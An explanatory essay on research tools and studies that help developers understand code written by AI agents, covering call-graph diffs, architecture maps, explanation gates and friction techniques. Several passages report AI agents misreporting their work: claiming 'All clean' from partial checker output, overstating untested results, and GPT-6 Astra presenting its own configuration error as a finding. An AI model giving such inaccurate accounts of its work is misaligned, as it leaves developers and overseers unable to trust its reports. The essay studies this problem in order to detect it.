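GitHub lists changed files in alphabetical order. Suppose an agent adds refunds to the online shop. The function that handles a refund request is in `accounts.py`, and it calls a function in `payments.py` to return the money. If the agent also changed the emails, the login page and the order history, the developer reads those files between the two refund functions.

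For *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026), one of the researchers went through 15 pull requests and judged which functions a reader would need to read to understand the code that calls them. Of 110 such functions, 58 were in a different file from the caller. *CG-Diff* also cites a study in which reviewers spent more time on the first file in a diff than on the last, so `payments.py` might get less attention simply because its name puts it later in the diff.

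Their tool, CG-Diff, ignores the file order and follows the function calls:

1. It finds the functions that changed and traces which of them call which.
2. It looks for starting points, meaning changed functions that no other changed function calls.
3. From each starting point it follows the calls and shows the functions in that order, as if they were all in one file.

Seven developers each reviewed one pull request with CG-Diff and another with GitHub's usual view. CG-Diff helped them orient themselves before they read the code closely, and they scrolled and searched less. But some functions appeared in several groups, which could be disorienting, and changes outside functions were easier to miss. For example, if the shop stores its two-second wait as a setting at the top of a file, a developer might overlook a change to it.

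The method also works less well when few calls connect the changed functions. In a sample of 7,490 pull requests, calls typically connected only 30% of the changed functions. If the checkout puts payment retries in a queue for a separate program to pick up, no direct call connects the two, so CG-Diff would probably show them as unrelated.

### Comparing the program before and after

*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a map of the program's parts and the connections between them. After each change, Rasoi compares the new map with the previous one and marks what the agent added, modified or removed. The developer can start with the whole system and zoom in on a single component.

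Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility app "more robust", and a "-1" on the map showed that the agent had also removed a warning sound. A diff would have included this deletion too, but as a few lines among many. Another developer had asked for a portfolio website to be split into modules. The map showed no new parts, which made the developer suspicious before running the code, which turned out to be broken.

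Ten of the 12 developers said Rasoi made them more confident in their understanding, while only two said it increased their trust in the agent. The study had no comparison group and didn't test anyone's understanding, so it's unclear whether the confidence was justified or whether an ordinary diff would have exposed the same problems. The developers mostly opened Rasoi after a large change or a failed debugging attempt, rather than watching it continuously while the agent worked.

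### How Vibe-GUIDE works

Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, put a map next to the chat and update it throughout the session. It works like this:

1. Vibe-GUIDE sends all the project's files to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asks for a map of at most eight modules, grouped by what the software does. A module might be called "Payment retries" even if its code is spread over three files.
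2. The model describes each module in plain language, lists its features and draws arrows between modules, with labels such as "feeds into". It also records which files and functions belong to each module.
3. The developer clicks on a module for details, or asks a question and gets a numbered path through the relevant modules.
4. The developer requests a change in the chat or directly from the map, where they can also ask the agent for suggestions. Requests from the map appear in the chat as well.
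5. While the agent reads or edits files, the matching modules blink. When it finishes, the changed modules stay highlighted until the next request, and a tracker lists what the agent added, changed or removed.
6. The model receives the new code and the old map and updates the map, leaving unaffected modules as they were where possible.

A "Focus Mode" shows finer detail around the modules relevant to the latest request, and the developer can keep any of it on the main map.

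In the researchers' example, Ana, a developer, takes over an expense tracker that wrongly merges two payments if they have the same date and amount. She asks why this happens, and the map leads her to a module named "Duplication & Transfer Detection" without her needing to know the name of the file or function. The shop's developer could find the retry code the same way, but not the reason for the wait if nobody wrote it down.

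### What the Vibe-GUIDE study found

Chou and colleagues randomly assigned 16 developers to use either the map and chat or the chat alone. Fifteen used AI coding tools several times a day. All 16 extended Python-Markdown, a library that turns simply formatted text into web pages. They had 15 minutes for each of three tasks. The tasks, in order, were to add callout boxes, turn these into numbered panels, and combine the panels with the table of contents.

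Everyone finished all three tasks and then took a comprehension test, during which they could still look through the project in their assigned interface.

| Median | Map and chat | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they built (0–16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Relationships among components (0–18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Exact locations in the code (0–5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Minutes on the first task | 10.1 | 9.5 |
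| Minutes on the second task | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Minutes on the third task | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Mental demand (0–6) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the agent (4–20) | 17 | 18 |

The main comprehension scores, in the first row, were about the same in both groups, so the map didn't clearly improve understanding overall. Both groups also scored low, typically getting little more than a third of the points for features the agent had just built for them.

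The map may have changed what people understood. Map users scored higher on how components relate, while chat users scored higher on where particular code is. Chou and colleagues argue that relationships matter more, because a developer can search for a forgotten location but has to read several files to work out how they fit together. That seems right. However, each group had only eight people, so chance could explain both differences. Map users could also look up relationships on the map during the test, so their scores don't measure how much they would remember without it.

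The clearest difference was in pace. People with only the chat took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while map users hardly slowed down. Perhaps the map saved them from working out the project again for each task. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and had looked at many measures.

Map users reported slightly higher mental demand, which Chou and colleagues interpret as a sign that these users stayed involved, but learning an unfamiliar interface could also increase mental demand. The map users' lower trust may not be an improvement, because the study didn't test whether they were better at noticing an agent's mistakes.

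Judging by the logs, participants mainly just looked at the map. They sent 43 of their 47 requests through the chat, and one person sent the other four from the map. After 19 updates in which the map identified changed modules, participants looked into a changed module before their next request only nine times. All eight map users admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. Participants in both groups pasted the task descriptions straight into the chat and could tell from the visible tests when they had finished, so they had little need to understand the code.

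Larger projects would be harder for Vibe-GUIDE. The whole project has to fit into one request to the model, and a map of eight modules leaves out much more of a large program than of a small one. Vibe-GUIDE also draws a new map whenever the developer reopens a project, possibly with different names. A developer who had learned the old map would have to match it to the new one.

### CopilotLens and the reasons for a change

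Maps show where the agent made a change, but the developer may also want to know why the code looks the way it does. CopilotLens, which Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Beyond Autocomplete*, tries to explain this after the agent has finished. It first lists the changed files with a short summary of each, and clicking on a summary opens the code. If the developer asks for more about a particular change, an AI model compares it with the rest of the codebase and reports:

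- existing functions, classes or documents that probably influenced the change, with links to them
- the conventions that the new code follows, such as how the project names things
- other ways to implement the change, with their advantages and drawbacks.

*Understanding User Mental Models in AI-Driven Code Completion Tools* (Desolda, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reports on design workshops in which 56 developers wanted short explanations on request, with links to documentation or examples. Keeping the details optional fits that preference.

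The alternatives could be especially useful, since a diff shows only the design the agent chose. CopilotLens works backwards from the finished code, so it can be used with any model, but the reasons it gives for the agent's choices are informed guesses. It might report that the agent based the payment retries on similar code for resending emails, even if the agent never opened that file. Ye and colleagues' claim that it reconstructs the agent's "thought process" is therefore too strong. They presented the design without a user study and left the evaluation for later.

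### Correcting code through its comments

PING explains code one statement at a time and lets the developer correct the code through the explanation. In *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding*, Di and Zhang (2025) give the example of a program that should write a number in binary, add up the digits and return the total in binary. For 150, which is 10010110 in binary, the digits add up to four, so the program should return 100. The generated program added the decimal digits 1, 5 and 0 instead.

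PING's comment above the faulty line reads "Convert N to a string". From this, the developer can see that the program never converts the number to binary before adding its digits, so they edit the comment to add that step. PING then regenerates only the code from that line onwards. The developer doesn't have to know the right Python commands or describe where the fault is.

Twelve people, ten of them professional developers, each tried three tools on different short Python tasks. Ten solved their task with PING, eight with GitHub Copilot, and three with a tool that built a program from successive instructions but didn't let them revise earlier steps. They averaged 14.7 minutes with PING and 16.4 with Copilot. The two-person difference between PING and Copilot could easily be due to chance. Di and Zhang didn't test whether participants understood the finished programs.

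Most participants relied on the comments to check the code and wrote no tests while they worked. But two people examined 385 of PING's comments and found that only 72% were fully correct, while 12% left something out and 16% contained wrong information. PING used a small, old model to write the comments, and a current model would probably make far fewer mistakes. Comments on every statement would also clutter a large change, so Di and Zhang suggest hiding them by default or writing one for each block of code.

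### How explanations go wrong

The comment in the binary example was useful because it accurately described faulty code. If PING had described what the line was supposed to do, the comment would have hidden the mistake.

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, tested models for this kind of error. They had a model explain a program, made a small change that altered its behaviour, and asked for a new explanation. In one case, they changed a function to return the last item in a collection instead of the smallest, but GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest.

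Across 150 changes to short programs written by people, GPT-4's explanations reflected the change 49% of the time and GPT-5.2's 85% of the time. Some of the failed explanations were too general to mention the altered detail, rather than strictly false. GPT-4's rate fell from 77% on single functions to 17% on programs that did several things at once, and the researchers didn't test GPT-5.2 on those more complicated programs. Even a true explanation can leave out the part that matters. A summary such as "retries failed payments" would be accurate whether or not the agent had deleted the shop's two-second wait.

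Estimates of how often agents misdescribe their work vary widely. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found clear mismatches in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They used an automatic score based on clues such as whether a description mentioned tests when no test file had changed, but in a sample checked by hand, the score caught only about 55% of clear mismatches. Among 432 descriptions that people judged at least partly wrong, the most common problem was claiming a change that wasn't in the code (45%).

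In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions claim by claim against the recorded conversation and actions. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. This check was much stricter and also covered claims that a diff can't confirm, such as whether a fix had reached the live service.

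Many false claims came from agents that had done real work. One agent tested a plugin with a simulated version of its host program and reported that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent, trying to fix silent audio, stated as fact that one browser function caused the silence, although its observations didn't rule out other causes. A developer who believed this would misunderstand the audio code, even if the agent's next fix happened to work.

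Large changes may be particularly hard to summarise. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents describe individual commits better than people do, but are worse at summarising a whole pull request.

A map can also mislead. If it lacks an arrow from subscriptions to the shop's payment code, a developer may assume that a change to payments can't affect subscribers. Neither the Rasoi study nor the Vibe-GUIDE study measured how accurate the maps were. Rasoi also has the coding agent draw the map of its own changes, so the same misunderstanding could appear in both the code and the map. The map still exposed the missing modules in the portfolio website, but a tool that depends on the agent to reveal its own mistakes won't always expose them.

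### Connecting explanations to evidence

Links to the code make an explanation easier to check. Vibe-GUIDE links modules to files and functions, and CopilotLens links to code that may have influenced a change. The developer still has to follow the link, and the code may not support the explanation. Where possible, it's safer for a tool to compute connections directly from the code, as CG-Diff does, than to have a model describe them.

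Tests show what the program does under particular conditions, so a tool should report those conditions along with the result. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent in the plugin case should have reported that the plugin started with a simulated program but had not yet been tested with the real one. The developer would then have known what to try next.

A record of an agent's actions can show whether the agent did what it reported. In one session, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean", although the checker can print the same line when it has found errors. Showing the full output next to the claim would have let the developer see whether there were any. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* that such records can also help AI reviewers, depending on how a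 tool presents them.

Comparing every sentence with a log takes too long, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to do it. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its warnings were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its warnings were correct. They haven't tested whether the warnings help developers make better decisions.

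The kind of evidence needed depends on the statement. For the shop's payment retries, a tool could pair them like this:

| Statement | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions use the same retry code. | Calls traced through the program | Connections that don't involve a direct call |
| The shop retries a failed payment after two seconds. | A test with a simulated card company | How the real card company responds |
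| All the payment tests passed. | The recorded command and its full output | Cases the tests don't cover |
| The wait prevents double charges. | The card company's documentation, or a colleague who knows | Whether this is still true |

A tool could collect the evidence for the first three statements automatically. If it finds none for the fourth, it should mark the reason as unconfirmed, as Waypoint does with unsupported assumptions in a plan.

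## Giving the developer part of the thinking to do

Putting evidence next to an explanation helps only developers who read it. In *Flowcode* (2026), a study of a programming environment for creative coding, users often skipped the AI's explanations and went straight to editing its code. Others read the explanation and skip the code. One participant in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* read the AI's long explanation but "missed a lot of vital information" that was in the code.

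Some tools therefore make the developer write a few lines, predict a result or explain a change before the work continues. Researchers call this friction, a deliberate delay that gets people to think about the AI's output before they use it.

### Why producing something helps people remember it

*Mitigating “Epistemic Debt” in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes one such tool, based on two findings from psychology. People remember material better if they recall it or put it into their own words than if they only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Students also learn more from a worked example when they explain it to themselves.

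Memory for code seems to follow the same pattern. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 26 students did programming tasks without AI and 29 did them with it. The AI group scored higher (89% against 69%) and finished in about 16 minutes instead of 24. Right afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of the AI group. When the researchers asked again later, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. A student can remember a line without knowing what it is for, though, so this is better evidence about memory than about understanding.

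A larger experiment found no benefit from producing solutions over evaluating them. Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, studied 220 students in an algorithms course at Purdue University. In each of six assignments, half the class solved a hard problem while the other half looked for mistakes in ChatGPT's answer to a similar one. The halves swapped roles midway through the course. They did about equally well on the midterm and on exam questions modelled on the homework.

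Either judging a flawed solution teaches as much as writing a solution, or neither exercise taught enough to matter. The experiment could easily have missed a small difference, because the exercise was worth only 10 of the 100 points in each assignment and each student did three of each kind.

### What the developer might do

Suppose an agent has moved the online shop's payment retries into the background. A tool could involve the developer in several ways:

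| Form | The developer's part |
|---|---|
| Writing a chosen part | Write the few lines that decide when to retry. The agent writes the rest. |
| Predicting | Before running the program, say what a customer will see if the first payment attempt fails. |
| Explaining | Before merging the change (adding it to the main program), explain why the retry can safely happen after the customer has left the checkout. |
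| Short quiz | Name the other feature that uses the same retry code. |
| Guided steps | Say what the shop should do after a failed payment, see the agent's code for that step, and go on to the next. |

A developer who knows about the double charges might remember them while writing the retry lines or explaining why the change is safe. One who doesn't may at least notice that they can't explain the wait. The quiz question tests knowledge of a connection between parts of the program, and a developer could answer it correctly without thinking about double charges.

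### Seven kinds of friction compared

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, built seven forms of friction for students. Depending on the version, a student had to:

- type over the AI's code line by line
- put scrambled lines of code in the right order
- find errors that the AI had inserted on purpose
- turn a plain-language outline into code
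- answer questions about parts of the code
- say what each step should do before seeing its code
- step through the program and predict the values of its variables.

The first study divided 82 students from a data structures course into eight groups of 10 or 11. One group just received GPT-4's code with an explanation, and each of the others had one form of friction. After four practice tasks, everyone wrote two similar programs without AI.

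Guided steps and trace-and-predict, the last two on the list, seemed to offer the best balance of learning and effort. The researchers revised both and tested them with another 42 students, who each used both revised versions and ordinary AI help. This time the students filled in missing lines of similar programs without AI.

| Average | Code and explanation | Guided steps | Trace and predict |
|---|---|---|---|
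| First study: score without AI (0–100) | 31.5 | 58.3 | 54.1 |
| Second study: score without AI (0–100) | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Second study: time on the AI task | 7.8 min | 14.3 min | 20.9 min |
| Second study: reported workload (0–100) | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |

Chance could explain the score differences in both studies. Guided steps had the highest scores in the first study and the lowest in the second, so it isn't clear that any of these techniques taught students more than reading the code and its explanation did. Kazemitabaar and colleagues calculated that the first study would have needed about 153 students to detect a difference of the size it found.

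After each task in the second study, students rated how confident they were that they could write or change similar code without AI. These ratings matched their later scores more closely with guided steps (a correlation of 0.26) than with ordinary AI help (0.16) or trace-and-predict (0.15). A correlation of zero would mean no relationship, and one would mean a perfect match.

Better self-knowledge would be valuable, because a developer who realises they don't understand a change can ask about it. But 0.26 is still a weak link, and the researchers didn't test whether it was reliably higher than 0.16. The reported significance levels match a sample of 84 results rather than 42 people, so the analysis apparently counted each student's two test tasks as independent, which makes the link look more certain than it is.

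Both studies also tested whether students could solve similar problems, not whether they understood a particular program they would have to maintain.

The students' complaints can help in designing better friction. One called typing over the code "extremely annoying", and retyping didn't seem to help people in Anthropic's trial. The inserted errors confused more than half of the group that had to find them. Several students given guided steps had a different solution in mind and felt they were guessing at the AI's solution. That would be a bigger problem for professionals, who often have good reasons to prefer another design.

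Guided steps might work better if people also build and run something. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with two that didn't give complete solutions. One of those two also let learners write, run and debug code as they went, and the learners who used it improved most, whether their initial test scores were high or low. Each of the three groups had fewer than 20 people, and the study measured problem-solving rather than understanding of generated code.

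### How the Explanation Gate works

The strongest result for friction comes from the experiment by Sankaranarayanan, who works at the company Extuitive. The Explanation Gate blocks generated code until the user has explained it. It is part of VibeCheck, a plugin for the Cursor editor, and works like this:

1. The user asks Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code and tries to add it to the program.
2. If the insertion has at least two lines or 50 characters, VibeCheck blocks it. It asks the user to explain the code's "causal logic" and how it handles state updates, meaning changes to the data the application is keeping track of.
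3. Another model, GPT-4o, scores the explanation from 1 to 5. Restating the code earns a 1, and identifying one relevant feature earns a 2. To get a 3, the user has to explain how the parts work together and why.
4. If the score is below 3, GPT-4o replies with two or three guiding questions, and the user tries again. Otherwise, VibeCheck lets the code through.

VibeCheck also reverses edits that users make to get around the gate. Sankaranarayanan chose a judge from a different company than the code generator because models may favour their own style. A learning designer helped calibrate the scoring, but the paper does not report how often GPT-4o agreed with human graders.

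### What the Explanation Gate experiment found

The 78 participants were 53 undergraduates and 25 recent coding bootcamp graduates. All knew some JavaScript, but none had professional experience with React, the JavaScript library they had to use. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 to work by hand, 26 to use the AI freely and 26 to use it with the gate.

Participants had up to 90 minutes to build an application in which students choose courses and check for timetable clashes. Everyone then lost access to AI, and the experimenter put a bug into their program. The enrolment code no longer waited for the server's reply or undid the change on the screen if the server failed to save it, so a course would appear in the student's schedule and vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

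| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 12 automated checks | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average time spent building | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Repaired the bug without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

77% of the people with unrestricted AI failed to repair their program, compared with about 38% of those who had used the gate. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the two groups had built about equally good applications. The test was also realistic in that participants had to fix a program they were responsible for.

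However, the gate may have prepared people for this particular bug. Its questions covered state updates every time, and the bug was a faulty state update. One of the sample answers used to calibrate the judge explained why the application should wait for the database before updating the course list. Among the gate users who found the bug, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. A bug in the code that checks for clashing times would have been a fairer test of whether they understood the whole program.

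Gate users also spent 16 more minutes building than the unrestricted group, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay alone might have helped. Adding a group that waited as long without explaining anything would separate the two effects. People who worked by hand are hard to compare with the other groups because they had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, so they were searching a less complete program.

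The six people who repaired the bug after using AI freely had asked it an average of 4.2 questions about the code, while the 20 who failed had asked an average of 0.4. Some people evidently do this thinking without a gate, as the high scorers in Anthropic's trial did.

### Quizzes and conversations about the code

A tool can also ask the developer specific questions about a program instead of requesting a general explanation. Teachers call these "questions about learners' code". According to *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025), students who answer them correctly are more likely to succeed in their course and less likely to drop out. So the questions are useful for finding struggling students, but the finding doesn't show that answering them improves understanding.

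*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questions students about their own programs for 16 minutes. The scores were unrelated to the quality of the submitted code, but matched how well the students were doing across their degree. They also distinguished between students whom the course's ordinary tests could not tell apart. A team could use a similar conversation to find out who understands a new payment system, although nobody has yet compared the AI examiner with human ones.

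Developers already do some of this thinking when they review a colleague's changes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about code written by AI. They said they gave more weight to their own reasoning than to tests or explanations supplied with the change when deciding whether to approve it. These are self-reports, not observations of their reviews. If an explanation were required, reviewers would have to write that reasoning down.

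### Learning and explanatory styles in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Output styles* describes two optional Claude Code settings along these lines. In the Explanatory style, Claude does the whole task as usual but adds short blocks labelled "Insight" to the conversation. Each block makes two or three points about the codebase or the new code, such as why Claude made a particular choice.

The Learning style adds the same blocks and also leaves some of the code for the developer to write. Claude does the routine work until it reaches a design decision, such as how to handle errors. It marks the place with a `TODO(human)` comment, explains what is already there, and tells the developer what to write and what to consider. It waits for the developer to write the lines, then comments on them and carries on.

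In the shop example, Claude might leave the developer to write the function that decides when to retry a payment. The developer would have to make that decision and express it in code, which takes more thought than answering a question about it. This applies the research on memory better than the Explanatory style, which only gives people more to read.

But Anthropic says that nothing enforces an output style, so Claude may not always follow it. The setting doesn't apply to most subagents, so they may return finished work that leaves nothing for the developer to do. Both styles also produce longer responses, which cost more.

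No published study appears to have tested either style's effect on understanding. *Output styles* gives no results, and Anthropic's account of the Trio trial mentions the two styles only as features designed to foster understanding. Participants in that trial used a different assistant.

### Time and annoyance

Building with the gate took about a third longer than building with unrestricted AI, but 24 minutes less than the average for people working by hand. Participants spent a median of 14.2 minutes on explanations over an average of 6.6 interruptions, or about two minutes each. At that rate, if a tool asked for a separate explanation of every file in a thirty-file change, the developer would spend about an hour explaining.

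Whether this saves time later depends on who fixes the bugs. Participants in the experiment took the repair test without the AI, but a developer at work can usually ask an agent to repair its own code. If the agent does this well, much of the benefit measured by the test disappears, though the developer may still need to judge whether the repair is right.

Most users of the gate (72%) at first called it "annoying" or an obstacle, but that doesn't prove it was useless. Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people justify their decisions reduced over-reliance on AI, but people liked them less than designs that allowed it. A company that chooses features by user ratings alone might drop the ones that help most.

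Some annoyance does point to bad design. Students who had to trace variables complained that they couldn't skip even the simple parts. The gate's question about state updates would make little sense for a change to a page's colours. A developer who has to answer pointless questions will probably stop taking the useful ones seriously.

### Pasted explanations and the off switch

Gate users had Claude beside their code and could have asked it to write their explanations. Sankaranarayanan doesn't report how often they did, and VibeCheck recorded only the length of each explanation. Users needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass, which suggests that many weren't just pasting in good answers. But at least one participant tried to pass with empty explanations and later failed to fix the bug.

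*Chatbot-Based Assessment of Code Understanding in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2026) proposes questions that are harder to answer with a general explanation pasted from a chat. The system would run the student's program on random inputs, ask for the value of a variable at a certain step, and follow up on vague answers. However, a coding agent can run the same program and report the value. The paper recommends unsupervised use mainly for practice.

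A developer who is determined to delegate the answer can do so whatever form the question takes, though a colleague who asks about the change in person is harder to fool. A tool could still help people who want to understand the code but tend to skip the work when they are busy.

Developers can also turn friction off. One command switches Claude Code back to its default style. VibeCheck was much stricter, but its users were in an experiment. At work, they might switch to another editor.

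### Experts and familiar code

Sankaranarayanan concedes that the gate might be pure overhead for experienced programmers, who may already understand the code well enough. The participants in the main experiments on friction were students or recent graduates, so there is little evidence either way. Sankaranarayanan suggests that the gate could require less as a user improves.

A tool would do better to decide when to question developers based on how well they know the relevant code than on their years of experience. A junior developer who wrote the shop's payment code may need fewer questions about it than a senior developer who has never seen it.

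*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes SHIELD, a prototype built at Accenture Labs that tries to give developers part of the thinking to do. SHIELD keeps a map of the concepts each developer has shown they know, starting with those in code they wrote by hand. When Claude Code makes a change, SHIELD looks for unfamiliar concepts that are complex or useful enough to be worth teaching, and adds a question to a queue beside the code. If the developer's answer reveals a gap, SHIELD offers a short lesson and then checks their understanding again.

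In the researchers' example, an agent changes how a payment service retries failed messages, so that the wait before each retry gets longer after every failure and varies at random. SHIELD prompts the developer to state the key idea behind the change. The developer's answer shows only partial understanding, so SHIELD explains the rest.

The researchers haven't yet tested SHIELD with users. It may also work less well for developers who no longer write code by hand, because there will be little to build the first map from. It also relies on the agent's account of its reasons, so if the agent invents a reason for the retry design, SHIELD may teach the developer that false reason.

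### When friction should appear and who should set it

Mehra and colleagues argue that friction should be selective and never block the developer, who decides when to answer. Selectivity makes sense because people learn to ignore frequent interruptions. But an optional queue of questions has the same weakness as an optional explanation, since a developer with a deadline may leave it until the code is already in use.

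A tool could also respond to signs that someone isn't engaging with the work. Pasting in the task description as a prompt is associated with weaker understanding, and *(Im)Paired Programming* proposes that when users do this, an agent could nudge them to review their program and rewrite the request in technical terms. This targets the people who seem to need help most. But copying a clear request can be sensible, and making people use technical words may not give them the understanding that usually goes with them.

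The risk of the change is probably a better trigger. The shop could let developers merge a new button without any questions, but require a short explanation before a change to how it charges customers. One question about the whole change, asked at a natural break, would be enough. The tool could ask for a prediction even earlier, while the developer is waiting for the agent to finish. If the tool withholds the code until the developer has answered, it should run the tests first, so that developers don't spend time working towards a faulty solution.

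Individual developers can reasonably control friction meant to build their own skills. The team has a stronger claim to control it when others depend on the code, because a misunderstanding also harms colleagues and customers. A team can make the Learning style the default for a project, but the style is an instruction, and Claude may not follow it. Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point, for anything that must happen every time. A team could use a hook to block changes to the payment code until somebody has explained them, and have a colleague rather than a model read the explanation.

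## When close collaboration is worth its cost

Reading plans, answering questions and writing explanations all take time. For many tasks, a developer can now reasonably skip most of this by letting the agent finish and checking only that the result works.

### The case for delegating

Agents can do long tasks without help. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers often ran several sessions at once. Someone running four agents can't follow every edit, and following one agent closely leaves the other three idle or unwatched.

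Agents also need less help than they used to. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. Most of these tasks still needed a person or failed, but if the trend continues, developers who follow every run will increasingly be watching agents do work they would have completed unaided.

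People who use agents want to keep them. Students preferred an agent even when they understood their code less well. Asked a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents.

Developers can also wait to understand code until they need to. Much of a program never breaks or needs changing, so any time spent learning that part is wasted. If a problem comes up, an agent can explain the relevant code, and by then the developer knows what to ask. An agent can also replace code that turns out badly. Willison, a software developer who writes about coding agents, met someone whose company had just used an agent to rewrite its iPhone and Android apps in React Native, a framework for building both from largely the same code. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the payments company Stripe said it had migrated 50 million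 lines of code in 24 hours. Agents may soon make it cheap to follow Naur's advice to throw away a program that nobody understands and start again, which was expensive in 1985.

### Where explanations and rewrites fall short

An agent can explain or rewrite only what it can find. If nobody recorded why an online shop's checkout waits two seconds before retrying a payment, the agent's explanation of the code won't include the reason, and its rewrite might remove the wait.

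If double charges follow, the agent may be wrong about the cause, or it may be unavailable. Info-Tech Research Group (2026) describes overlapping outages at several AI vendors and warns that having accounts with more than one vendor doesn't guarantee access. Governments can also cut off access. Tech Jack Solutions reported that a US government directive took Anthropic's Fable 5 out of general use in June 2026.

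The developer or the company also has to answer for the damage. Osmani argues that once AI-written code runs in hospitals, banks and public services, investigators won't accept the excuse that the AI wrote it and the team didn't fully review it.

### How much time agents save

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial between February and June 2025. Experienced developers worked on open-source projects they already knew, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

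METR began a new trial in August 2025 but no longer trusts its design, as Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

| Developers | Period | Time per task with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 developers from the original trial | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
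| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Many developers were no longer willing to do half their work without AI, as METR's trial required. One compared it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. Participants who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably saved more time than the trial measured, but can't say how much more.

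Giving everyone the same task avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted this design by having participants try to speed up a script that trains an AI model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot shows how much a better model helped with a task whose result is easy to measure. It doesn't compare working with and without AI, or show whether participants understood the faster script.

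Writing code faster doesn't mean finishing products equally fast. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research in which developers using AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in the new software they released. One possible reason is that people still have to decide what to build and check that it works. In June 2026, Orosz estimated in *Ideas* (2026) that developers were generating at least twice as much code as six months earlier, and considered this a problem for quality and reliability.

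### How good the work is

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do and grades the results as it would grade an employee's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met that standard.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. A person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes in their work, some of which could easily get past an automatic check. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Because the experiment ran to completion, somebody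 had to think about the result to see that it was wrong.

Epoch's tasks include graphic design and research planning, but the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. The scores may therefore understate how well agents write software. Epoch dropped one basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Success varies so much between tasks that it makes sense to hand over one kind at a time, once an agent does it reliably. OpenAI's agents needed no human help in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users.

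The mistakes that remain may be harder to spot. Mollick (2026) says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the new model's weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. A developer who skims a change for obvious slips will find fewer, but the design could still be wrong.

### Testing heavily instead of reviewing

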